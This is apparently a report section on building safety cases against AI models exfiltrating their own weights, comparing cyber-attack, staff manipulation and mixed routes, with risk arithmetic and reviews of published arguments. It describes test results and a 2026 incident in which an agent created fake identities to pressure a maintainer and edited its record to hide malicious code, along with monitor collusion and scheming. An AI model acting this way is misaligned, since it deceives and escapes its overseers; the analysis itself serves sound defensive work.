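Zero Energy ended when the model gained administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. To escape from a real company, a model would still have to find the weights and move them out. AISI ran the test with the internet off, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model could move them out. Tests of whether a model can rent computers and run a copy of itself cover what happens after the weights have left, so they support a claim about how much harm an escaped model could do, not whether it could escape.

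Containment can help most when the model tries to move the weights. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the developer lets at most one gigabyte a day leave its network without special approval. Copying everything would take about 2,000 days, however skilled the model was. But a model with administrative control might be able to raise the limit, so the developer has to show that no account on the model's network can change the equipment that enforces it.

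The developer also has to notice an attack in time. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre points out that Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. It doesn't rule this out either. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team that left an alert until the next morning might be too late.

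This is much less time than a developer might have to respond to misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical model with a confirmed dangerous capability, so the developer has to base its safety argument on safeguards. It allows the developer about a month to respond to signs of rising risk. The figure is arbitrary, but a response that took anywhere near a month would be too late to stop an escape that took hours.

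The developer can red-team a control argument about cyber-attack by having the model itself, with its safeguards off, attack a copy of the company's network. To show with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of attempts get past the defences, the developer would need 459 failed attempts in a row. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price 459 attempts would cost about $77,000. The real cost could be higher, because a model that keeps failing may continue until its budget runs out. The model might also hold back, so the developer would still need human attackers and other models.

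### Alignment

OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stops work that looks unauthorised, but warns that such safeguards cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable. To test Astra's alignment, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Even 300 tests without an attempt would rule out only attempt rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence.

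Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes AISI tests in which Astra tried to attack simulated software projects outside its assignment. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet use, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly banned it. At that lower rate, a company that gave Astra 1,000 similar tasks a day would still expect about four attempts a day. Models under test also reached real outside systems in 2026, including in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge in AISI's *Incident Report*.

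Sol and Astra would need different safety cases. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so a developer with a similarly hardened network might still argue that Sol could not break through, but could hardly argue that it would not try. Even the argument from inability would be fragile. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports AISI's caution that Sol might succeed with more time or computing power. For Astra, the developer has to rely on containment and alignment.

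Together these still fall far short of the example tolerance. Even if only 1% of attempts got past the defences, meeting it would require the model to make no more than one attempt every 10,000 years on average, and no published alignment test comes close to showing that attempts would be so rare.

### Comparing the two branches

Both branches now depend on safeguards and on the model's inclinations, but a developer can test the safeguards against cyber-attack much more easily.

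| | Manipulation | Cyber-attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per trial | About £3 for a short chat with a member of the public, or £1,100 for eight hours with a skilled professional | About $168 for a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy |
| Realism | Low, because participants are strangers with little to lose | Potentially high, if the developer copies its own network and includes its security team |
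| Repeatability | Each trial needs a new participant | Evaluators can reset the network and run it again |
| Can the developer verify a fix? | Only with large groups of people | Yes for a known flaw, but not for flaws nobody has found |
| Arguments still open | Control and trustworthiness, with inability as partial support | Control and trustworthiness, with inability only for weaker models |

The difference is greatest when the developer tries to verify a fix. If a model broke in through the same software flaw on every run, then fails several times in a row after the developer repairs it, the developer has good evidence that the repair worked. Evaluators can get this evidence within days.

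For manipulation, Dassanayake and colleagues propose two kinds of safeguard. Disruption protocols control what information employees receive from the model and how they see it, while fortification protocols strengthen people and technical defences against manipulation. Suppose a company trains its staff to resist manipulation, and this cuts the model's success rate from 1% to 0.5%. Evaluators would need about 4,700 people with the training and 4,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. At £1,100 per person, the test would cost over £10 million.

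Software testing has less of an advantage for flaws that nobody knows about. The Astra models found ways through Zero Energy that its designers had not planted, so a developer who repairs every flaw one model finds may still leave others for the next model to find.

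## Adding up the routes and covering mixed attacks

A developer who has supported separate claims about manipulation and cyber-attack still has to show that the two risks together stay within the tolerance. Adding the risks of separate routes is simple, but mistakes arise when the developer multiplies the failure rates of defences that can fail together, or overlooks attacks that need both a person's help and a technical exploit.

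### The sum over the routes

Let A be an escape by manipulation in a given year, and B an escape by cyber-attack. Clymer and colleagues give a rule for the probability that at least one of them happens:

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

Here P(A | not B) is the probability of an escape by manipulation in a year with no escape by cyber-attack. Multiplying the two brackets gives the probability that neither happens, and subtracting this from 1 gives the probability of at least one.

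The rule is exact, but developers would struggle to estimate P(A | not B), because they test each route separately. They can use a simpler upper bound instead:

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

The sum counts a year with both kinds of escape twice, so it may overstate the total but never understates it. If P(A) is 0.5% and P(B) is 1%, the sum is 1.5%. The exact total is 1.495% if the two are independent, and 1% if manipulation succeeds only in years when a cyber-attack does too. The true total is at least as large as the larger of the two probabilities, so the sum is at most double the true figure. The estimates for the separate routes are likely to be wrong by much more than that.

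Repeated attempts are harder to combine. A developer might treat *n* copies of a model as *n* independent chances of escape, each with probability *p*, and calculate the probability of at least one escape as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Clymer and colleagues reject this because a developer that catches one attempt will react. In their strictest example, the developer withdraws all its AI systems after the first clear attempt, so an escape happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one.

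With two routes, the model's overall chance of escaping depends on whether an alarm on one route also closes the other. In the earlier invented example, where 0.1% of attempts at manipulation succeeded and 5% led to a report, a persistent model had about a 2% chance of success. Suppose each cyber-attack has the same 0.1% chance of success and a 20% chance of triggering an alert. If each alarm closes only its own route, the model also has about a 0.5% chance of escaping by cyber-attack. If either alarm closes both routes, a model that alternates between them has about a 0.8% chance of escaping, but a model that understood this could use manipulation alone and keep its 2% chance.

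A model may also learn from failures that nobody notices. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the model some failed practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

### Dividing the tolerance

The upper bound lets a developer give each claim a risk budget, which is its share of the total tolerance. For a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ a year, the budgets might be 4 × 10⁻⁷ for cyber-attack, 4 × 10⁻⁷ for manipulation and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the residual claim about unlisted routes. If each risk stays within its budget, the total stays within the tolerance, whether or not the routes are independent.

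Any other division that adds up to 10⁻⁶ would work equally well, so the developer has to justify its choice on other grounds. Dassanayake and colleagues give 10⁻⁶ as an example total but no rule for dividing it. One reason to give one route a larger share is that its risk is harder to reduce or measure. Severity is not a reason to favour either route, because both end with the weights outside the company.

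Measurement costs can also guide how the risk budget is split. The number of failed trials needed to show that a success rate is below some limit is roughly inversely proportional to that limit. If the model is equally likely to attempt either route, testing is cheapest when each route's risk budget is proportional to the square root of its cost per trial. An eight-hour manipulation session with a professional costs roughly nine times as much as a run on AISI's Zero Energy range, so manipulation would get three times the risk budget of cyber-attack. This would make testing about 20% cheaper than an equal split. But a reviewer might reasonably object to allowing more risk from manipulation only because it is more expensive to measure.

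The residual budget is the easiest to abuse, because no test can show that the developer has exceeded it. Suppose the estimates for cyber-attack and manipulation add up to 9.9 × 10⁻⁷. The developer could assign the remaining 10⁻⁸ to the residual claim and declare the total acceptable, but that would imply that all the routes nobody has thought of are together about 100 times less likely than the two it knows about. The developer should set the residual budget before it estimates the risk from cyber-attack and manipulation, based on what its general barriers, such as a limit on outgoing data, can support.

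### Shared causes

Both routes depend on whether the model tries to escape, so they are not independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it tries, and that if it does, it has a 20% chance of escaping by manipulation and a 30% chance by cyber-attack. The overall probabilities are 0.2% and 0.3%, which add up to 0.5%. The true total is 1% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44%, assuming that the two attacks succeed or fail independently once the model is trying. Because of the shared cause, the sum slightly overestimates the risk, which is safer than underestimating it.

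But the developer can't update the two estimates separately. If it caught the model genuinely trying to escape by manipulation, it would know that escaping was one of the model's goals, and the probability of a successful cyber-attack would rise from 0.3% to 30%. A team responsible only for the software might see no reason to change its estimate.

Shared causes are much more dangerous when the developer multiplies probabilities, as with the two approvers whom the same model had briefed. Different kinds of defence can also fail together. Suppose an attack must get past a software monitor and a human reviewer, each of whom misses 1% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss the same attack 0.01% of the time. But both rely on the same activity log, and a model that can alter the log can deceive both. If altered logs cause a tenth of each one's misses, both miss the same attack about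 0.11% of the time, eleven times the independent figure.

Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several defences that were supposed to back each other up. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami disabled almost all the backup diesel generators. Adding another generator in the same basement would have lowered the calculated risk without making the plant much safer.

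*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same conditions. The paper compares seven alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing and tentatively concludes that the techniques share many of them. The analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring, so it bears mainly on trustworthiness arguments.

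They also conclude that a less reliable technique can be more valuable if it fails for different reasons from the existing defence. For example, if the existing defence fails 1% of the time, adding one that fails independently 20% of the time cuts the joint risk to 0.2%. Adding one that fails only 1% of the time, but always at the same time as the first, leaves the risk at 1%.

In an AI company, the most likely shared cause may be the model itself. Dassanayake and colleagues recommend layers of defence against manipulation, including an AI monitor that reads the model's conversations with staff and a second AI system that asks the model to back up its claims. If both run on copies of the model they check, they could help a misaligned model. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that monitors might collude with the model in this way.

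Other shared causes are a rushed release and tampering with the safety evidence. A rushed release might make engineers careless and security staff slow to investigate. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that attacks on the assurance infrastructure can be a risk pathway of their own. A model that could alter test records would undermine the claims about both manipulation and cyber-attack.

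### A worked example of a mixed attack

The table compares a mixed attack with the two separate routes. Its one-year probabilities are invented and set far above the example tolerance to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Route | Probability of escape | Which test would count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical attack alone | 1% | Cyber-attack |
| Manipulation alone | 0.5% | Manipulation |
| The model gets access from a person (5%), then attacks the software from there (40%) | 5% × 40% = 2% | Neither, if each test keeps the other route closed |

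The mixed route adds 2%, more than the other two together. A developer that added up only its two test results would report 1.5%, but the upper bound for all three routes is 3.5%.

The risk from the mixed route can be so large because each of its steps is easier than a complete attack. An engineer who would never copy the weights might still lend the model a login to fix an urgent problem, and that login might make the weights much easier for the model to reach. Testers would miss this if their cyber-attack tests gave the model only its usual permissions and nobody to talk to, and their manipulation tests counted a success only when a participant copied the files.

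The developer also has to multiply the 5% by the 40% success rate of a technical attack *after* the model has obtained access. If the developer used the 1% from its ordinary cyber-attack test instead, it would estimate the mixed risk at 5% × 1% = 0.05%, which is forty times too low.

Leaving out mixed attacks can also lead the developer to choose a less effective fix. Halving the success rate of purely technical attacks would lower the total by 0.5 percentage points. Halving the chance that someone gives the model access would lower it by 1 percentage point, but neither test result would improve.

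This problem remains even if the safety case counts every attack that depends on a person's decision as manipulation. The manipulation claim would then cover the borrowed login, but the evidence would still cover only people who copy the weights themselves.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, a model being tested attempted a mixed attack on real people. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times using seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

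In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent researched the maintainers and created several false identities to pressure one of them. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence that harm resulted.

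The attack needed both working code and a person's approval. An ordinary cyber range has no maintainer to persuade, and the persuasion studies by Hackenburg, Akbulut and their colleagues gave participants no code to approve. Neither kind of test would have measured the agent's chance of success.

The incident doesn't provide a reliable rate for such attacks. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, or about 21% of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it. But these runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some runs also shared a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in some runs with correct instructions.

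There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the incident to self-exfiltration. The agent was trying to finish its task, and AISI says that no agent tried to break out of the test environment. Nobody had told the agents not to use social engineering, and AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its targets were real. Those targets were strangers, whereas an internal model would deal with colleagues who already trusted it. The account also comes largely from AISI. Scientific American reports that AISI declined its interview requests, although AISI says it intends to work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review.

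The incident makes it harder to argue that models will keep to one kind of attack. It also shows the value of unrelated defences, since a human reviewer rejected the code and AISI's network monitoring separately flagged unusual traffic. Neither defence was certain to work in time. The alert came on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised activity began, and AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI judged that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

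### Covering mixed attacks in the safety case

The most direct remedy is to add a third claim, that the model will not exfiltrate its weights by combining manipulation with a technical exploit. This claim needs its own share of the risk tolerance, so the other shares have to shrink. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ might be split into 3 × 10⁻⁷ each for cyber-attack, manipulation and mixed attacks, and 10⁻⁷ for the residual claim.

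Mixed attacks also need their own tests, which are expensive if evaluators run the whole attack each time. To show with 99% confidence that fewer than 0.01% of mixed attacks succeed, evaluators would need to see about 46,000 failed attacks in a row. If each attack took an eight-hour session, participants' pay would come to about £50 million.

Testing the two stages separately is much cheaper. Evaluators could show that fewer than 1% of attempts get access from a person, and that fewer than 1% of technical attacks starting with that access succeed. Together these limits keep the success rate of the whole attack below 0.01%. Each stage would take 459 trials without a success. Only the manipulation stage needs human participants, and it would cost about £500,000. Multiplying the limits is valid because the technical test starts where the manipulation test ends. But evaluators have to give the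 model the most useful access that an employee could provide, or the technical test will understate the risk.

A developer could instead test each branch as if the other had partly failed. The cyber-attack testers would give the model an engineer's login, and the manipulation testers would give it private messages it might find by breaking into a server. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest something similar within the manipulation branch, where evaluators could test the measures that detect and disrupt manipulation without the measures that strengthen staff and security.

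This is cautious, but it can make a fairly safe system look dangerous. In the worked example, the cyber-attack test would produce a success rate of 40%, although the model has only a 5% chance of getting the access that the test assumes. The developer also has to decide how many defences to assume have failed. Six defences, each either working or not, give 64 combinations. Testing only the combinations with one or two failures reduces this to 21, but misses a common cause that disables three at once.

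The remaining option is to make an explicit claim about how the routes interact. In the framework by Clymer and colleagues, the developer assesses interactions between subsystems by identifying strategies that are easier in combination, estimating whether AI systems could carry them out, and predicting whether they would try. In one of their examples, AI systems that help run hospitals or electric grids privately threaten to disable them unless the developer's staff help the systems exfiltrate their weights. A developer that looked only for people who hand over logins would miss this mixed attack, which starts with technical power.

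For a single model inside a company, the interaction claim could be that no single employee can grant access that makes the weights easier to reach. In the worked example, this would cut the success rate of the technical step from 40% to 1%, and the risk from the mixed attack from 2% to 0.05%. The developer could support the claim largely by checking permissions, which is cheaper than recruiting participants. However, researchers who need the weights for legitimate work would have to wait for a second approval, and the developer would have to check again whenever permissions changed. The claim also does not cover a model that manipulates two employees.

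Developers should probably start with the interaction claim, because its evidence doesn't depend on how persuasive the model is. They could then run staged tests for any useful access employees can still grant. Threats like the one against hospitals would need a separate argument, since they don't depend on permissions inside the company.

### Confidence across several claims

The calculations so far have assumed that each claim is true. But a developer may be only 95% confident that the risk from manipulation is below its budget, and that confidence is different from the risk itself. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and past forecasts of this kind have been right 19 times out of 20, the 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are, not how sunny it will be.

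A safety case needs all its claims to be true, so confidence in the case falls as the number of claims grows. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, gives two ways to calculate this overall confidence. If the claims are independent, the developer can multiply together its confidence in each claim. Otherwise, it can add up its doubts about the claims, where doubt is 1 minus confidence, and subtract the total from 1.

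If a developer is 95% confident in each of three claims, the 5% doubts add up to 15%, so the developer can be sure of only 85% confidence that all three are true. Multiplying the three confidence levels gives 85.7%. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only multiplication needs it. The chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the doubts, however the claims are related.

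Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to part of the template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that a company could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. This small part had seven components that needed a confidence estimate. For overall confidence to reach 95%, each component would need about 99.3%, which Barrett and colleagues think would be extremely difficult.

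Low confidence can matter far more than how the developer divides its budgets. If *c* is the confidence that all the claims are true, and *q* is the probability of an escape in a year if at least one is false, the overall probability of an escape is at most:

*c* × 10⁻⁶ + (1 − *c*) × *q*

With *c* = 85% and *q* = 1%, this is about 0.15%, or 1,500 times the tolerance. Even if *q* were one in 10,000, the total would be about 16 times the tolerance. In both cases, nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so moving 10⁻⁷ from one branch to another makes almost no difference.

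Barrett and colleagues also point out that these methods tend to give more thorough safety cases lower scores. A case with two claims at 95% has a guaranteed confidence of 90%, and adding a claim about mixed attacks at 95% lowers it to 85%. The developers of Assurance 2.0 allow authors to raise the result by hand, but Barrett and colleagues warn that such adjustments are subjective. No upward adjustment is needed in this example. The shorter case assumed there would be no mixed attacks, and it scored higher only because it left out the doubt about that assumption, which should have been included in its confidence in the completeness claim.

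A developer can raise its confidence in a claim by supporting it with two different arguments. If each alone would justify 80% confidence, and they could be wrong only for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong is 20% × 20% = 4%. But two arguments can also fail for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, tests of a model's ability to manipulate people and tests of its willingness to do so both become unreliable if the model recognises that it is being tested. If there is a 10% chance that this has undermined both, the two arguments together can't justify more than 90% confidence.

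The same doubt can affect the whole safety case. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) shows how to examine this by varying the confidence in one assumption and recalculating the confidence in the top claim. The method also records disbelief separately from uncertainty, which would help a reviewer distinguish a claim about manipulation that tests have contradicted from one that nobody has tested.

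*Assurance 2.0* suggests a rougher exercise that doesn't need precise estimates. The developer gives each claim an exaggerated value, such as 95% for high confidence and 5% for low, then changes the values to see which affect the result most. If every claim depends on the model having shown its full ability in tests, lowering confidence in that assumption to 5% lowers confidence in the whole case to 5% or less. The developer would then learn more from another search for deliberate underperformance than from a few hundred more trials in either branch.

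## Choosing between one argument for all routes and one for each

A developer could write a monolithic safety case, with one argument meant to hold against every route, or a decomposed case, with a separate argument for each. One reason to consider a monolithic case is that a single false assumption can undermine every branch of a decomposed one. A developer that could show the model would never try to leave, for example, would not have to discuss manipulation and cyber-attack separately. The proposal by Dassanayake and colleagues leads to a decomposed case.

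### How each design fails

A monolithic case needs no list of routes, so it can't fail by omitting one. But if its one argument is wrong, the developer has no support for any part of the top claim.

A safety case split by route can fail in more ways. The top claim loses its support if any branch is false, if the list omits a route, or if no branch covers an attack that combines routes. Splitting the case therefore doesn't by itself make the conclusion more secure. Two arguments back each other up only if they cover the same route, and evidence that the software is sound doesn't show that the model can't persuade an engineer to help it escape.

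A decomposed case gives the developer a better idea of what has gone wrong. Suppose the developer discovers that the model recognises most tests of its intentions. If it had based a monolithic case on those tests, it would have to start again. In a decomposed case, the cyber-attack branch might still hold because it relies on a limit on outgoing data, and the developer would know that the manipulation branch needed the work. Separate branches also let the developer match the evidence to each route, and let a reviewer see immediately if a branch has no evidence.

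### Arguments that cover every route

A trustworthiness argument naturally covers all routes at once, because a model that would not try to escape would not try by any route. But the evidence is less general than the claim. If a developer gave a model 500 simulated chances to exploit a software flaw and none to manipulate a colleague, a clean record would be weak evidence that the model would not try manipulation. The developer therefore still needs a list of routes to design the tests, even if the argument itself does not include one.

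An inability argument can also cover every route if it concerns something that every escape requires. Call this precondition X. If no escape is possible without X, the probability of an escape is at most the probability that the model has X. But some routes might not need X. If *r* is the probability of an escape by one of those, then:

P(escape) ≤ P(the model has X) + *r*

The developer has to show that *r* is small by searching for routes that don't need X, although the monolithic design was supposed to make that search unnecessary.

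### Stealth and situational awareness

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. In their August 2026 paper on understanding in AI safety decisions, Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse the argument for RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5, and its safety target is a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent causes unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

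The authors halve this target of 1 in 10,000 twice, giving 1 in 20,000 to harm involving human malice and 1 in 40,000 each to mistakes and scheming. The figure for scheming is therefore a risk budget, not an estimate of how likely scheming is. The authors acknowledge that nobody derived the original target. The scheming budget also has to cover both harm through the robots' code and direct attacks on RobotCorp's own systems, but the draft gives the full 1 in 40,000 to the first and leaves nothing for the second.

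Barrett and colleagues support the claim about the robots' code in three ways. The agent lacks the ability to scheme, code review would catch harmful changes, and physical limits on the robots would prevent injuries. The first of these comes from Google DeepMind and has four steps:

1. Human employees under ordinary company oversight cannot cause unacceptable harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy.
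2. AI systems resemble people in the relevant ways, so a misaligned one would need the stealth of the most skilled humans.
3. It would also need basic situational awareness. It would have to know facts about language models and how companies deploy them, relate those facts to its goals, and seek out information about its current setting.
4. Gemini 2.5 does not have both abilities, so it cannot cause unacceptable harm by scheming.

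The logic is sound, since a model that needs two abilities cannot succeed if it lacks either, but the premises are weaker. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which Stephen Barrett also led, describes the support for the first step as an intuitive analogy rather than evidence. The reviewers offer two counter-examples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

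Only the CrowdStrike loss exceeds the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but both losses far exceed RobotCorp's limit. Both incidents show that ordinary oversight can let a single disastrous change through, contrary to the assumption in the first step. Because they were accidents, they don't show what a saboteur could do. On the fourth step, the reviewers judge that Google DeepMind's tests only weakly support the claim that Gemini lacks the two abilities in actual use.

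The argument does not clearly cover manipulation. An engineer might copy the weights because the model has convinced her that it is suffering. The model may need some stealth to keep the monitors from noticing their conversations, but she can conceal the copying herself. She also supplies much of the situational awareness, because she knows where the weights are and who watches them. The model would still need to understand that it is an AI system and that a company is confining it, so situational awareness is more clearly required here than stealth.

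A further problem with the first step is that the overseers are among the people the model could manipulate. The reviewers list manipulation by the model's outputs as one weakness of human oversight, along with time pressure and the tendency to trust automated systems too readily. A developer arguing that the model will not manipulate its overseers therefore can't assume that they will do their job.

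When Barrett and colleagues compared their case with British guidance on human insiders, they were surprised to find that they had not considered how the agent might influence employees. They expect to drop the inability argument from future versions.

Manipulation does come up in their argument about code review. RobotCorp would hide the agent's explanation of a change from reviewers during their first reading, then test this by comparing how many faults reviewers find with and without the explanation. The trial is only proposed, and the authors warn that the agent's description of a change could still steer a reviewer's attention. Even so, it would produce evidence about how people respond to the model, which tests of stealth and situational awareness do not.

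### A shared trunk with branches

A developer can also combine the two designs by putting the evidence that bears on every route into a shared argument, then adding a separate argument for each route to cover whatever the shared one leaves out.

Anthropic's risk reports come close to this. In the 2025 pilot, Bowman and colleagues found that general points about Claude Opus 4 gave significant reassurance about most pathways but were not enough on their own, so they also examined the most important pathways one by one. They called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that the risk met a limit set in advance.

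In February 2026, Anthropic made four general claims about Claude Opus 4.6. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how well each would cover manipulation of staff.

| General claim | Main support | Weakness as evidence about manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained by current methods is unlikely to pursue dangerous goals consistently | Experience with similar models, and training tasks that give little reason to seek power | A model could manipulate someone in one unusual situation without having a consistent goal |
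| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals | Simulations, study of the model's internal activity, monitoring and outside tests | In one test with several agents, it was more willing than earlier models to manipulate others when told to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Unreliable performance on complex tasks, and tests of its ability to sabotage work | A model that can't fool evaluators might still persuade a colleague who isn't looking for signs of misalignment |
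| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards | Tests of reasoning and of long software tasks | An engineer can do the planning for it |

Anthropic does not consider any of the first three claims sufficient alone, but it concludes from them together that the model is very unlikely to have consistent dangerous goals. It admits that its argument is weaker against goals that appear only in certain situations.

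Anthropic also explains when a pathway needs more than the general claims. For each pathway, it judges how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be. A model that misbehaved often would need the consistent goals that Anthropic thinks it lacks, and one that attempted something complex would probably make a visible mistake. Anthropic therefore relies more on monitoring and other pathway-specific measures when a pathway requires less frequent misbehavior or less difficult steps.

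By this rule, persuading an engineer seems to need its own branch more than anything on Anthropic's list. Anthropic rates self-exfiltration as requiring infrequent but complex misbehaviour. If an engineer did the technical work, the misbehaviour might be simple as well as infrequent, and no pathway with a definite rating from Anthropic is both. Persuading a security-trained engineer might be harder, but the developer would need evidence about people to show it.

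The shared part of the argument also makes it easy to count the same evidence repeatedly. Anthropic cites the model's lack of dangerous tendencies under all eight pathways. If Anthropic is wrong about those tendencies, all eight risks rise together, though a reader might mistake the repeated evidence for eight separate reasons to be confident. Anthropic also lists 13 claims whose failure could cast doubt on its assessment. One is that ordinary security makes it difficult to exfiltrate weights, but none concerns how easily the model could win over staff.

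### Dividing the case in other ways

A developer could instead divide a safety case by safeguard. For a model like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the branches might be alignment training, containment and monitoring. This suits the way companies divide the work, since each team can write about the safeguard it runs. But employees operate all three safeguards, and none of the branches is about employees. Someone can raise the limit on outgoing data, dismiss an alert or decide that a worrying test result doesn't matter. A model that persuaded people to do these things could weaken every safeguard while each team's technical evidence remained accurate.

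Dividing the case by stage, such as training, internal use and public release, lets the developer give a model more freedom as evidence accumulates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* makes a good case for this. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting Mythos Preview work more widely inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. The institute concludes that developers should rely less on pre-deployment tests and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could sometimes take concerning actions, even though it appeared to be the company's best-aligned model to date.

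Manipulation can span several stages. A model could earn an engineer's trust during supervised testing and use that trust six months later, when she has more authority and the company has relaxed its checks. A 24-hour review can't reproduce that relationship. Each stage might look safe on its own, so the developer would need to keep a record across stages of which privileges staff had given the model and why.

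Clymer and colleagues divide the case by subsystem and leave interactions between subsystems until last. Manipulation always involves at least a model and a person, so a developer that treats these as separate subsystems won't assess manipulation until the final step. By then, the developer may have little time or money left for tests with human participants.

A developer can use any of these divisions if it also checks each part for influence over people. Dividing by route requires a claim about manipulation, so the check doesn't depend on anyone remembering it.

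### Modular cases and the problem of the whole

Older industries have long divided safety cases into modules. The supplier of a component writes a safety argument for it, and the company that builds the complete system uses that argument in a larger one. Barrett and colleagues point to standards for industrial equipment, cars and railways that require the supplier to state the conditions under which its argument holds. The car standard, for example, lets a supplier assess a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into, provided the supplier states its assumptions about use, which the carmaker then has to meet.

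RobotCorp could not use Google DeepMind's argument this way. The original claim covered only internal use at Google, where the company could make assumptions about its own oversight. It also concerned far greater harm than RobotCorp would tolerate, and it had unresolved weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the inability argument was really a control argument, because it depended on oversight that customers don't receive with the model.

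The same practice could help a developer join its manipulation and cyber-attack branches. The security team might show that the model can't reach the weights as long as no employee gives it a login with more privileges than its own. It would state that condition in its argument, and the manipulation team would have to show that the condition holds. If employees sometimes lend logins, the manipulation team can't show this, and the two teams learn before the model does that it might reach the weights by persuading an employee to lend it a login.

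Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", covering only the first phase of a model's training, because the phases of development affect one another and a safety case should evaluate the system as a whole. Splitting a safety case by route could create a similar problem. If a change in training made the model better at explaining its code, it might also become better at persuading the engineers who review that code. A security team that looked only for software flaws would miss this.

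Their own example uses branches, so they don't object to branching itself. It divides the goal of avoiding catastrophe into two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and dangerous weapons capabilities, and supports the argument about each with measures taken during development, deployment and afterwards. For exfiltration, their approach would mean starting the manipulation branch with early decisions, such as how the developer trained the model and how many employees can move the weights, instead of with tests of the finished model. Cutting the number of those employees from 200 to 10 would remove most of the model's potential targets, whatever the results of the persuasion tests.

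### Effort, precision and bias

A decomposed case takes more work. Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the company publishes these reports every three to six months. A team of four spent 12 weeks on the RobotCorp trial. They fully developed only the argument about scheming through the robots' code, and they had not yet gathered evidence for that argument's new safeguards.

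Dividing the argument by route takes extra work, but people with different expertise can offset some of it by writing and reviewing different branches at the same time. A fraud specialist could assess the manipulation branch without understanding network security. However, reviewers who stay within their own branch will miss attacks that combine routes. Two of the reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument took one branch each and then criticised each other's work, which reduces that danger with little extra effort.

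More branches also mean more numbers, which can look more precise than they are. RobotCorp's 1 in 40,000 came from dividing an unexplained target by four, though it looks carefully calculated. A monolithic case that claims only that the risk is "very low" is vaguer but may misrepresent the evidence less. A developer that wants branches but can't estimate their probabilities could grade each one in words, as Anthropic does.

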